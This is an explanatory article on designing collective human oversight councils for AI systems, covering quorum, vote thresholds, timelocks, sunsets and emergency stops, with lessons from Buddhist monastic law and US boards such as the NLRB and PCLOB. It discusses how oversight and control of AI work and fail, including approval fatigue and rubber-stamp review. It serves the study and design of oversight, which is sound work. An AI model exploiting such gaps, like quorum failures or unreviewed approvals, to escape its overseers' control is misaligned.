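# Collective human oversight bodies for AI systems: quorum, voting, timelocks and legitimacy

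## What a collective oversight body is and why one is used

A collective oversight body for an AI system is a group of people that holds defined powers over the system and can use them only by a set procedure. It may be a council, a committee of a company's board, or a community modeled on the Buddhist sangha, a monastic order whose members settle common business by formal acts of the assembly. A decision binds the system only when enough eligible members have made it by that procedure, so members' private opinions are not binding. AI companies and outside researchers have set up or proposed such bodies, but most of the experience with their rules comes from monastic law, public boards, committees that monitor medical trials, and groups that govern blockchain software by vote.

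The simplest alternative is to put one person in charge, but that person may be ill when needed, misread the evidence, give way to a superior or take a bribe. A group with no rules avoids this dependence on one person but leaves nobody able to act. For example, ten engineers on a mailing list cannot stop a system if nobody has settled how many of them must agree or who then cuts the power.

Research on human oversight gives some support to the worry about single overseers. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, groups their failings into lack of competence and harmful incentives. He cites Ben Green, who surveyed oversight policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the functions those policies assign them. Some rely too much on a machine's advice (automation bias) and others too little (algorithm aversion), though Laux notes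 that researchers still dispute the evidence on both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a slower decline, in which overseers lose their skill because AI now does the work that kept them in practice.

A group protects against some of these failings but not others. If one member is absent or bribed, the rest can still decide. But members who have all read the same misleading report, or all lost the same skill, will make the same mistake. This is called a *common-cause error*, and adding members does little to prevent it.

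Beyond adding people, Laux proposes building distrust of the overseers into the institution, as democracies do with officeholders. He lists six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. A committee whose members serve for life, give no reasons and answer to no court would satisfy perhaps one of the six. Laux addresses his argument first to public institutions and bases it on democratic theory, not on trials comparing committee designs. It is a good reason to try collective oversight, but it doesn't establish how many members a committee should have.

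### The terms

The *charter* is the written rules that create the body and set its powers, membership and procedure. A *valid decision* is one that the right people make, on a matter within their power, by the required steps. The *quorum* is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. The *voting threshold* is the number or share of votes that a decision needs to pass. Depending on the charter, that share may be of the members present or of all seats. *K-of-n approval* requires any k of n named people to approve an action before it can happen, as when any three of five keyholders can open a safe.

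A *loosening decision* gives the system more permissions, resources or freedom. A *tightening decision* restricts, pauses or stops it. An *emergency stop* is a tightening decision that takes effect at once. It usually needs fewer approvals than other decisions and lasts for a limited time.

A *timelock* is a fixed delay between when a decision is approved and when it takes effect, during which people can examine the decision and cancel it. A *veto* is the power to cancel an approved decision before it takes effect. A *sunset* is a date on which a power or decision lapses unless someone renews it.

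Decentralised autonomous organisations, or *DAOs*, use many of these devices daily. A DAO is a group that governs shared software or funds by voting. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, can carry out the group's decisions.

### Oversight and control

A designer has to distinguish watching and judging a system from being able to change what it does. Everyday speech and much regulation confuse the two. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate them in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, starting from research on company boards. In that field, Cullen and Brennan (2017) found that some writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan adopted an older definition of control, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and reserved "oversight" for watching over what other people do.

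Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. They define control as operational and as happening before or while the system runs. Examples include programmed limits, sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and shutdown procedures. Oversight happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs the damage and gives people reasons to prevent the next failure. Oversight depends on control for prevention. When monitoring software alerts a person to an anomaly, that person can prevent a failure only if they have a control to use. Similarly, red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, finds flaws that somebody still has to fix.

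On this division, a council that votes to stop a system is exercising oversight, because it acts at the level of governance. The stop itself is control, and machinery carries it out, for example when a server withdraws the system's credentials or a scheduler blocks the next job. A council without such machinery can watch the system but cannot stop it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a preprint that proposes a general framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that people who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it create an illusion of human control. A council that has a working stop button but receives no reports is hardly better off, because it cannot tell when to press the button. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing that no form of oversight can do without.

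The members need not operate the controls themselves. Cullen and Brennan, who studied the boards of investment funds, concluded that a board cannot handle control, monitoring and oversight all at once. If this also holds for AI, a council would do better to make judgments and give orders, and leave the controls to staff and software that must obey it. The analogy is loose because a fund's managers are people whom the board can question and dismiss, but both bodies are short of time and attention.

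*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assesses oversight using two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour respond to human reasons. *Tracing* requires that the behaviour lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A system fails tracking if people can intervene only in extreme cases, and it fails tracing if the manager named as its overseer neither understands it nor can change it. The book's example of failing both is an Indian ration shop that depended on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was really responsible when it turned someone away.

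Responsibility for a decision is harder to trace when a group makes it. If nine people vote, they share the result, and each can blame the other eight. A single accountable manager makes responsibility clearer, at least on paper, so a collective body's charter has to restore that clarity by specifying who answers for what.

### Why the body does not approve every action

One way to combine oversight with control is to require the system to get approval before every action. This can work for slow systems that take few actions, but a system that acts at machine speed can make requests faster than people can review them. For example, an automated laboratory that starts one experiment a minute starts 1,440 a day. A council that spent three minutes on each would need 72 hours to review one day's experiments.

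Manheim and Homewood call the general problem a speed mismatch, in which harm arrives before a person can understand the situation and react. Their simplest example is a car's fuel injector, which engineers control with limits set in advance because no human could supervise each stroke. A lack of understanding can also prevent oversight, even when speed does not. They argue that real-time human oversight is not meaningful when a language model changes the code of a complex program, since even the program's developers often do not know what a given change will affect. A person watching the edits will catch few errors, though tests can catch some. Manheim and Homewood also warn about "human in the loop" roles in which someone clicks to approve what the computer has already decided, because these make an automated process look supervised.

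Approval is harder still for AI agents, which pursue a goal through long chains of actions using tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over about a month, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and ended with a loss. The paper stresses that the failure lay in the whole operation rather than in any single output. A supervisor who approved each sale separately might well have passed most of them, because a small discount looks harmless until it is added to the rest of the month's sales. The paper concludes that the oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act fit such agents poorly, since the agents are meant to work largely without people.

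Repeated approval also tires people. When the US government consulted on the security of agents, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, because users who see many confirmation prompts begin to accept them unread. Anthropic's measurements of its own users suggest that experienced users shift their attention from approving each action to monitoring the agent, since they let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

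By mid-2026 the common advice from AI safety researchers, developers and governments had accordingly shifted towards having people decide at selected points, chosen by how risky and sensitive an action is and whether it can be reversed. A system that has proved reliable may be given more freedom. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond a boundary the user has set.

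A collective body is slower than any single approver, which leaves it three kinds of ruling. It can grant or withdraw *permissions*: which tools the system may use, how many computers, and which networks. It can set *thresholds*, such as a spending limit or an error rate, at which software blocks an action or passes it to a person. And it can order *stops*. Between meetings, software and staff apply these rulings to thousands of actions that no member sees. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over time, and compliance oversight of its legal and contractual duties. In this framework, a council belongs mainly to the last two layers, which are slower.

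The weak point of this arrangement is its limits, which work only as far as the people who set them in advance foresaw the situation. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can foresee enough for the most capable systems, and they caution against treating oversight or control as sufficient for the safety of many proposed autonomous systems. The same doubt applies to a well-run council, because its procedure can make a decision careful and legitimate without making the system governable.

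### Three meanings of "timelocked power"

A body of this kind rules in advance and at intervals, so it matters a great deal when its rulings begin and end. Designers sometimes use the term "timelocked power", which can describe three arrangements that restrain different parties.

In one kind of delay, the body's own decisions wait before they take effect. For example, if a council approves a wider permission for an AI system at noon on Monday, the system receives it at noon on Wednesday unless someone with the power to cancel the decision does so first. The delay restrains the majority that carried the vote. Only this arrangement is a timelock in the strict sense, which comes from smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain.

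Alternatively, the delay can apply to the system's requests, and so restrain the system. If the system asks for access to a new database, for example, the request is held for a fixed period so that the body has time to refuse it. The charter must specify whether an unanswered request is approved or refused when the period ends, because a body that fails to meet will in effect have chosen that outcome.

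The phrase can also refer to a sunset, meaning that the body's power lapses after a set time. A council's authority to grant permissions may last one year, or a restriction may end after a month unless the members renew it. Laux's periodical mandates apply the same idea to the people in office.

The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is by what happens if no one acts. With a timelock, the approved decision takes effect; with a delay on requests, the outcome depends on how the charter treats silence; and with a sunset, the power or decision ends. One charter can use all three.

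### The council of nine

An invented example makes the numbers easier to follow. A research company runs an automated system that designs experiments, carries them out on the company's computers and reads the results. From time to time it asks for wider permissions: more computing power, say, or the freedom to start longer experiments without asking. A council of nine members oversees it under a charter with these rules:

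- **Ordinary business.** At least 6 members must take part, and a majority of those present passes a decision.
- **Loosening decisions.** At least 7 of all 9 seats must vote in favour, however many members attend. The decision takes effect 48 hours after approval.
- **Emergency stop.** Any 3 members can stop the system at once. The stop lapses after 14 days unless 5 members confirm it.

The 48-hour wait is a timelock on the council's own decision, and the 14-day limit is a sunset on the stop.

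## The steps of a valid decision, from notice to record

Under the council's charter, a wider permission needs seven votes, but the votes alone do not make the decision valid. Seven members could meet without telling the other two, or vote on wording that some of them had misread. A charter guards against both problems by requiring a fixed series of steps.

A decision begins with a *proposal*, in which a named person asks for something definite and becomes answerable for it. *Notice* tells every entitled member what the body will decide and when, so that a faction cannot meet while its opponents are away. Someone then states the *motion*, the exact words that members will accept or reject, because members who vote on a loose description may each be approving something different. The *time for objection* guards against haste by letting members point out flaws before the vote. The *vote* replaces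 the chair's impression of the room with a count. The *announcement* establishes the result and when it was reached, so that staff don't act on rumour. Finally, the *record* lets someone who was absent check all the earlier steps.

If an essential step is missing, the decision is *void*, meaning it counts as never made, however many people voted for it. A valid but mistaken decision stands until someone overturns it on appeal or the body reverses it.

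### The sangha's formal acts

Buddhist monastic law sets out these steps in great detail in the Vinaya, the part of Buddhist scripture that governs monastic life. The American monk Thanissaro Bhikkhu explains the reason for this formality in the chapter *Community Transactions* of his modern commentary on the Pali version. A local community acts in the name of the whole sangha, so other communities may question whether its acts should stand, and following the correct form is one way to earn their trust. An oversight council is in a similar position towards everyone who has to live with its decisions but took no part in making them.

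The simplest formal act is an announcement to the community. For weightier business, a competent monk recites a *motion*, which states the matter and a proposed resolution. Some acts also require one or three *proclamations*, each of which repeats the motion and asks anyone who disagrees to speak. A motion alone can authorise a monk to question a candidate for ordination. Appointing the official who runs a vote takes a motion and one proclamation, and the ordination itself takes a motion and three. *Dharmaguptaka Vinaya* (2018), a booklet on the code of another Buddhist school, describes a pause after each proclamation for members to state their disagreement, so more important acts allow more time for objection.

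The act is also void if the monk recites the proclamation before the motion, or gives only one proclamation where the rules require three. Extra repetitions do not invalidate it.

### Who must take part

The Vinaya sets four sizes of assembly, and a larger one can do everything that a smaller one can.

| Monks needed | Acts the assembly may perform |
|---|---|
| 4 | All acts except full ordination, the Invitation (a ceremony at the end of the rainy season) and rehabilitation |
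| 5 | Also the Invitation, and ordination outside the middle Ganges valley if one of the five is an expert in the Vinaya |
| 10 | Also ordination in the middle Ganges valley |
| 20 | Also rehabilitation of a monk who has completed a penance for a serious offence |

A monk does not count towards the quorum if he is suspended, is outside the boundary of the meeting's territory, or is himself the subject of the act. The texts also exclude a levitating monk, because he is not properly in the territory. The rule against counting the subject of the act carries over most easily to AI. A manager whose project would gain from a wider permission should not count towards the quorum that grants it.

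Besides having a quorum, the assembly must be *complete*, meaning that every qualified monk within the territory attends or sends his consent. If thirty monks live there and four meet without telling the rest, the four have a quorum for most business but cannot validly do any of it. This rule serves much the same purpose as notice does for a modern committee, because overlooking one monk invalidates the whole act.

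An absent monk sends his consent to the meeting through another monk. The texts allow this for illness, and in one story for monks who were busy making robes. If the messenger wanders off on the way, the consent has not arrived and the act is void. If he arrives but falls asleep before reporting it, the consent counts. The messenger cannot pass the consent on to a third monk. The later Commentary, an ancient explanation of the rules, calls this "leashed-cat consent", after a cat that does not come however hard one pulls. When a monk is too ill to give consent, the others carry him to the meeting, or meet where he is if moving him would endanger him.

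Absent members' later agreement does not make up for an incomplete assembly. The Second Buddhist Council, an early gathering that ruled on disputed practices, rejected letting some monks act first and get the others' agreement when they arrived.

A completeness rule also lets any member sabotage a meeting by leaving it. dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* makes it an offence for a monk to walk out of a discussion without giving his consent if he does so to make the assembly incomplete. He commits no offence if he leaves because he is ill or because he believes that the assembly's act will be improper.

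### Silence, protest and the rare vote

Most acts pass without a vote count. In Rhys Davids's 1881 translation, *Vinaya (2)*, the reciter asks those in favour to be silent and those against to speak. A protest from a single qualified monk stops the act, whatever his reason, although the community may take the matter up again later. If the group intimidates him, he can tell the monk sitting next to him instead of addressing the meeting. The community can look into the motives of a monk who blocks a sound act, which discourages frivolous protests.

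Silence is weak evidence of agreement when people are afraid. In Buddhist texts, a group of monks carried out an improper act and threatened anyone who protested. The Buddha allowed four or five monks to protest together, two or three to voice an opinion, and one monk alone to resolve silently that he did not approve. The silent resolution clears him of the offence of taking part, but it does not count as a protest.

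The sangha votes in some disputes over what the Buddha taught or what the rules require. Thanissaro sets out the procedure in *Adhikaraṇa-samatha*, the chapter on settling issues. The community first tries to reach a unanimous decision. If it fails, the disputants go to a monastery with more monks, and then to a panel of experts. The monks may decide by majority only if all these steps fail. They appoint an official who hands out coloured tickets, one colour for each side, and chooses whether the ballot is open, whispered or secret. The Commentary recommends a secret ballot when many members lack scruples.

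Unlike in a modern vote, the official running this one must belong to the side that is right about the teaching. If the other side wins, he annuls the result and holds the vote again, up to three times according to the Commentary. After that he adjourns the meeting and looks for more monks who hold the correct view. The vote is meant to confirm an answer already assumed to be right, so the chair of an AI council who ran votes this way would be rigging them.

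### An ordination from start to finish

Suppose a young man asks to join a community outside the middle Ganges valley. If his hair is longer than two fingerbreadths, the monks must inform the community before they shave his head. Thanissaro's *Ordination* traces this rule to a young metalworker who ran away to a monastery after a quarrel. When his parents came looking for him, the monks, who had not known him with hair, truthfully denied having seen him. His parents then found him there and called the monks liars. This step is the procedure's closest equivalent to modern notice, and it is fairly relaxed, because the monks may go ahead even if someone who is asleep or meditating has not been told.

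The candidate becomes a novice by putting on robes and taking refuge in the Buddha, his teaching and the sangha. He also takes a preceptor, a monk of at least ten years' standing who will be responsible for his training. The formal act of ordination comes next, with at least five monks present.

The assembly sends the candidate out of earshot and authorises a competent monk, by a motion, to rehearse the questions with him. The questions cover thirteen possible obstacles to ordination, such as certain diseases. This instructor returns first and reports that the candidate is ready. The candidate then comes in and asks for ordination, which is the proposal. After another motion, a monk asks him the same questions so that the whole assembly hears his answers before it decides.

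The reciter then states the motion, naming the candidate and his preceptor, and makes the three proclamations. Any qualified monk can stop the act by protesting during the recitation. If nobody does, the candidate becomes a monk at the end of the third proclamation, and the reciter announces, "The Saṃgha is in favour of it, therefore it is silent." The early texts required the monks to measure a shadow at once to record the time of day. Communities now write down the clock time and the date, with the names of the preceptor and the reciters.

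### What makes an act void

Thanissaro groups the tests of validity under four headings. The *object*, here the candidate, must qualify for the act. The *statement* must have all its parts in the right order. The *assembly* must reach the quorum. Every qualified monk in the *territory* must have attended or consented, and there must be no valid protest. An act that fails any of these tests is void.

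The Parivara, a later part of the Vinaya, describes separately how a motion and a proclamation can fail. In Horner's (2014) translation, *Vinaya Pitaka (4)*, a motion is invalid if it leaves out the matter, the order of monks or the individual concerned. A note gives the example of a reciter who says "one desires ordination" instead of naming the candidate. The monks who kept silent would not have agreed to ordain anyone in particular.

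Some breaches of the rules void a decision, while others only bring a penalty. Under Buddhist monastic rules, a candidate under twenty, counted from conception, does not become a monk even if the assembly performs the ceremony correctly. If a candidate's parents have not given permission, the ordination is valid, but the monks who ordain him commit a minor offence. An AI council's charter should make the same distinction. Failing to notify a member ought to void a decision, but filing the minutes a day late probably should not.

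When an act of the sangha is void, another community may meet and redo or reverse it. But valid acts are final, and a monk who agitates to reopen an act he knows to be valid commits an offence.

In the sangha, a decision's validity also depends on whether the outcome was deserved. In an account on dhamma.gift, a resident monk named Kassapagotta stopped providing meals for visitors he had been looking after. They accused him of an offence and expelled him when he denied it. The Buddha ruled that the expulsion was reversible and unfit to stand, because Kassapagotta had done nothing wrong. A unanimous verdict that clears a guilty monk is also invalid, and the case can be reopened when new evidence appears. An AI council could not work this way, because if every error of judgment made a decision void, the staff who carry out the council's orders could never tell which ones to obey. The council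 should treat a decision as *void* only for defects that someone can check from the record, such as a missing notice or a miscounted vote.

### The council's checklist

Suppose the charter of the nine-member council also requires five days' notice. A decision to give the research system more freedom would then go through these steps:

1. A named member or manager submits a written proposal that identifies the system, the new permission and its limits.
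2. The secretary sends all nine members the exact wording and the supporting evidence at least five days before the meeting, and confirms that each member has received them.
3. The chair reads out the motion, and the secretary checks that it matches the notice word for word.
4. The chair asks each member for objections. The council settles any objection about procedure before it votes.
5. Members vote by name. At least 7 of the 9 seats must vote in favour, and silence does not count as a vote.
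6. The chair announces the result and the time, which starts the 48-hour timelock.
7. The secretary records the wording, notice, votes, objections and time, and sends the record to the staff who control the system's permissions. They check it against this list before they change anything.

Suppose the system may run experiments of up to 24 hours without asking, and the notice proposes raising the limit to 72 hours "on the company's own computers". One member has no objection and stays away. At the meeting, someone suggests deleting "on the company's own computers" so that the system can also use rented machines elsewhere. All eight members present vote in favour.

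The decision has one more vote than it needs, but it is void because the motion no longer matches the notice. The absent member agreed to miss a discussion about longer experiments, and nobody told her that the system might move to machines the company cannot switch off itself. Her vote alone could not have changed the result, but if she had persuaded two of the other eight, the motion would have had six votes and failed. The other eight also did not have five days to study the risks of outside machines. The limit stays at 24 hours until the council either passes the original wording or sends out the new wording and votes again. The absent member cannot make the decision valid by agreeing afterwards, for the same reason that the Second Council refused late consent.

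The rule that voids this decision comes from the council's charter, and the closest equivalent in the Vinaya is the requirement that a motion state its matter. A charter could reasonably exempt amendments that only narrow a permission, such as a change from 72 hours to 48, since a member who accepted the wider version has little reason to feel misled.

### Limits of the model

The Vinaya is a set of rules with stories about why each was needed. It shows which failures its compilers worried about, but not how often communities that followed the rules made good decisions. The rules also depend on conditions that an AI council will often lack.

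The monks in an assembly share the same training. They live under one code, and before they hear an accusation on a regular recitation day, they hold a question-and-answer session on the relevant rules so that everyone can judge the case. A council might include an engineer, a lawyer and a member of the public. If the lawyer says nothing about a technical motion, she may not have understood it, so the checklist requires a spoken vote.

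Another requirement is meeting face to face. On Thanissaro's reading, a monk counts as present only if he sits within arm's reach of another monk at the meeting. People that close can see a neighbour hesitate and hear a whispered protest, whereas on a video call they may not be able to tell whether silence means consent, fear or a lost connection.

The sangha also expects near-unanimity. If one objection could block the council, a single stubborn or bribed member could stop every loosening decision. That might be tolerable, because the system would keep its existing limits, but the same rule for tightening decisions would let one member keep a dangerous system running. With the council's threshold of seven, it takes three members to block a loosening decision.

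Monks who cannot agree can also separate. The Vinaya recognises cases in which two groups of different affiliation each perform valid acts in the same territory without the other's consent. Two rival councils could not share an AI system in this way, because the system cannot both have a permission and lack it. A single council also has no neighbouring community to redo its defective acts, so its charter has to name someone outside the council who can declare a decision void. An invalid ordination can be performed again, but this person should act before the 48 hours are over, because experiments that the system has already run under a void permission cannot be undone.

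## Quorum: how many members must take part

Even with proper notice of a meeting, some members may not come. Without a quorum, two members of the nine-member council could turn up, vote 2–0 and bind the seven who stayed away. A quorum prevents this, but it also means the body can decide nothing when too many members are ill, travelling or unwilling to attend, or when too many seats are vacant. The sangha faced the same problem when it required larger assemblies for weightier acts, since ten monks are harder to gather than four.

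When six members attend, the council's quorum, four votes are enough to pass ordinary business, because it needs only a majority of those present. Four is less than half of the nine members. The quorum has no effect on loosening decisions, which need votes in favour from seven of the nine seats, so at least seven members must take part anyway. A charter can easily leave unclear whether a majority is counted from the members present or from all seats. "A two-thirds majority with a quorum of six" could mean four votes (two-thirds of the six present) or six (two-thirds of the nine seats).

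### Overlap, blocking and availability

To guarantee that any two meetings share at least one member, the quorum must be more than half the seats. If a body has *n* seats and a quorum of *q*, two meetings that each just reach the quorum have 2*q* attendances between them. Only *n* different people can fill these, so at least 2*q* − *n* must attend both. With nine seats and a quorum of six, at least three members (12 − 9) attend both meetings and can warn the others if the second contradicts the first. With a quorum of four, there might be no overlap. Four members could order an outside audit of the research system on Monday, and four others could cancel it on Tuesday without knowing that anyone had ordered it.

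The overlap ensures someone notices a contradiction, but it doesn't prevent one. Suppose members A to F meet on Monday, and A, B, C and D vote for the audit. On Tuesday D to I meet, and E, F, G and H vote to cancel it. Both votes pass 4–2, though nobody has changed their mind. A charter can require any motion that reverses an earlier decision to name that decision. A stricter rule would require five votes, a majority of all nine seats, for every decision. Any two groups of five among nine people share at least one person, so both motions could pass only if someone voted for the audit and for its cancellation.

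It takes *n* − *q* + 1 absentees to block a meeting, which for the council is four. This gives four members more power by staying away than by voting. Suppose five members want to cut the system's computing budget and four oppose it. If all nine attend, the cut passes 5–4. If the four opponents stay at home, the meeting has no quorum and the budget stays as it is. If one of them comes to argue against the cut, her attendance completes the quorum of six and the cut passes 5–1. Loosening decisions don't have this problem because they need seven votes out of nine seats, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

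The Vinaya makes it an offence to walk out to spoil an assembly. A council's charter could remove members who repeatedly miss meetings without good reason. Alternatively, it could lower the quorum from six to five for a second meeting on a motion that failed for lack of a quorum. The five supporters of the budget cut could then pass it even if their opponents stayed away. The second meeting would still share at least two of the council's nine members with any ordinary meeting (6 + 5 − 9 = 2).

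Whoever writes a charter also needs to know how often the council can reach a quorum. Suppose that each member answers an urgent call within an hour with probability 0.7, independently of the others. There are 84 ways to choose six people from nine, so the chance that exactly six answer is 84 × 0.7⁶ × 0.3³, or 26.7%. The chances of exactly seven, eight and nine are 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%. These add up to a 73.0% chance that the council can reach its quorum of six within an hour. The table compares this with other quorums, and with a scheduled meeting that each member attends with probability 0.9.

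| Quorum of nine | Fewest votes that can pass a motion by majority of those present | Members sure to attend both of two meetings | Absentees who can block | Reached within an hour (0.7 each) | Reached at a scheduled meeting (0.9 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 90.1% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 73.0% | 99.2% |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 46.3% | 94.7% |

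### Why urgent business needs a different number

No single quorum in the table suits every kind of business. A quorum of six fails less than 1% of the time at scheduled meetings, and it guarantees that any two meetings share at least three members. In an emergency, it would fail more than a quarter of the time. A quorum of three would almost always be available, but it would let two members settle routine business, and two meetings might have no members in common. A charter therefore needs a separate quorum for each kind of decision, based on what the decision does. The council's charter lets any three members order an emergency stop. Seven members are much harder to find within an hour, but that matters less because a decision to give a system more freedom can usually wait.

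The 99.6% chance of finding three members assumes that absences are independent, which they won't be on a public holiday. If each member answers with probability 0.2 on a holiday, the chance falls to 26.2%. Adding more members who keep the same holidays would help less than an on-call rota. If four members are on call and each answers with probability 0.95, at least three will answer 98.6% of the time.

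### Requiring certain kinds of member

If a quorum is only a head count, six engineers from the research company could make up the council's quorum while its lawyer and its outside members were away. The Common Rule, the US federal regulations on research with human subjects, addresses this problem for institutional review boards, the committees that approve such research. Except in expedited reviews, a majority of the board must be present, including at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. If the only such member leaves early, the board has to stop voting until one is present again.

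The rule ensures only that the nonscientist is present, and she can still lose every vote. It also lets her block a meeting by not attending. Suppose the council required an outside member at every ordinary meeting and had only one. If each member had a 0.7 chance of being available within an hour, the chance of assembling a valid quorum of six in that time would fall from 73.0% to 56.4%. With two outside members, either of whom could satisfy the rule, it would be 70.0%. A charter that requires a certain kind of member should therefore appoint at least two of them.

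### A labour board with two members

Vacancies can prevent a quorum for longer than absences, because absent members usually come back but a seat may stay empty for years. The best-documented quorum failures caused by vacancies come from US public boards.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. It can also delegate cases to panels of three, on which two members make a quorum. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Rules That NLRB Lacked Authority to Issue Decisions* (2010) describes how the board tried to use this rule to keep deciding cases despite a shortage of members. In 2007 its four remaining members expected vacancies and delegated all their powers to a group of three. The delegation took effect on 28 December, and one of the three left on 31 December, when a temporary appointment expired. The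 other two continued as the group's quorum. By late March 2010 they had decided nearly 600 cases, according to Mondaq (2010).

The Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by 5–4 in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* on 17 June 2010, with Justice Stevens writing for the majority and Justice Kennedy for the dissenters (SCOTUSblog, *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board*). The Court held that a group of three must keep three members for the delegation to remain valid (Fisher Phillips, *Supreme Court Rules That Two Member NLRB Did Not Have Authority*). On this reading, two members can decide a case while the third is ill, but not after the third seat has fallen vacant. The ruling cast doubt on hundreds of decisions, some more than two years old.

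The nine-member council could have the same problem. If it delegated its powers to a committee of three with a quorum of two, and one of the three resigned, the remaining two would exercise the powers of all nine. The council's charter should specify whether a committee can still act after losing a member. Someone should also check the number of sitting members before each decision takes effect, because a court that finds the defect two years later cannot undo the experiments the system has run in the meantime.

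The labour board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026. National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that the board could issue no final decisions in between, but its regional offices continued to investigate some complaints and hold union elections. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) explains that the board's first published decision after the gap allows regional directors to keep using their delegated authority if the board loses its quorum again. Unlike the delegation of 2007, this arrangement has regional directors handle the earlier stages of cases and leaves the final decision to the board.

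Even after the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) regained a quorum, it could not do everything a full board could. By tradition, not statute or board rule, the NLRB overturns its own precedents only with three votes. From January 2026 it had two Republican members and one Democrat, so the Republicans could win ordinary cases but left Biden-era precedents in place. A third Republican joined in August. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) lists four sitting members in November and predicts challenges to those precedents. An AI council can get the same protection by setting the vote threshold for its most serious decisions as a share of all seats, including vacant ones. A short-handed council could then do routine work but not make major changes.

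### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews US counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. By law it needs three of its five members for a quorum. In 2025 President Trump removed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, and The Record reports that the board was left with a single Republican member. The remaining member, Beth Williams, pointed out that the board had also worked without a quorum in 2017–18 and 2021–22. She said it was now "in a stronger position than ever before" to keep working, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

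Her confidence came partly from a policy the board adopted in October 2024, while it still had a quorum. PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) allows remaining members to give their own advice and testify to Congress. Staff can continue projects that the full board started, including by requesting documents and conducting interviews. Without a quorum, nobody can issue advice or reports in the board's name, or ask the attorney general for a subpoena. Staff may publish a "Staff Report" if a board with a quorum began the project, all remaining members approve, and the report makes clear that no quorum voted for it. If no members remain, staff cannot publish oversight reports.

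These safeguards weaken as the board shrinks, because when only one member is left, unanimous approval means one person's approval. In April 2026 the board released a staff report that supported surveillance under Section 702, a law that allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden attacked it as the work of a former Trump appointee and told the public not to "fall for it". The board's spokesperson replied that its rules allowed such reports. Both points can be true. The policy kept the staff working and required an honest label, but it could not provide the disagreement among members that gives a board's report much of its weight.

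LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district court ruled their removals unlawful. The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), finding no wording in the board's statute that restricted the president's power to remove members. The two members argued that removing them would leave the board without a quorum and unable to do its duties. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about the labour board and had still let the removals there stand while that case continued.

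The appeal was then put on hold pending another case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in that case that Congress may not protect members of independent agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. In November 2026 a lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told an appeals panel that Congress had meant the privacy board to be independent, since it had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the argument but no ruling.

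A private company's AI council can lose its quorum in the same way as the privacy board, even though American constitutional law won't govern the council. The availability calculation assumes that absences are random and independent, but two removals and a planned departure left the privacy board with one member. Anyone who can remove members, or decline to replace them, can deprive the council of its quorum, and the remaining members can't rely on a court to restore it quickly.

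### Keeping a short-handed body at work

One remedy is to appoint an *alternate* for each member, who takes the seat when the member cannot. If members and alternates each answer within an hour with probability 0.7, independently, at least one person will be available for a given seat 91% of the time. The council's chance of assembling six then rises from 73.0% to 99.4%. But alternates weaken the overlap rule. Two meetings will still share three *seats*, but a member may fill a seat on Monday and her alternate on Tuesday, so nobody might attend both. Alternates therefore need to have the full record of earlier meetings and follow the system's work before they have to step in during an emergency.

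Alternates can cover a missed meeting, but a permanent vacancy needs *automatic succession*, in which the next person on an agreed list takes the seat. This prevents the appointer from paralysing the body by doing nothing, provided the appointer cannot rewrite the list at will. The charter also has to define which powers the successor inherits. If the privacy board loses its last member, its policy names an acting director, who can supervise staff and sign contracts under $500,000 but has none of a member's authority over the board's mission. A board can lose all its members, as the federal regulator of credit unions briefly did in 2026, according to Law360's *NCUA No Longer Leaderless As Crews Sworn In, Named Chair*.

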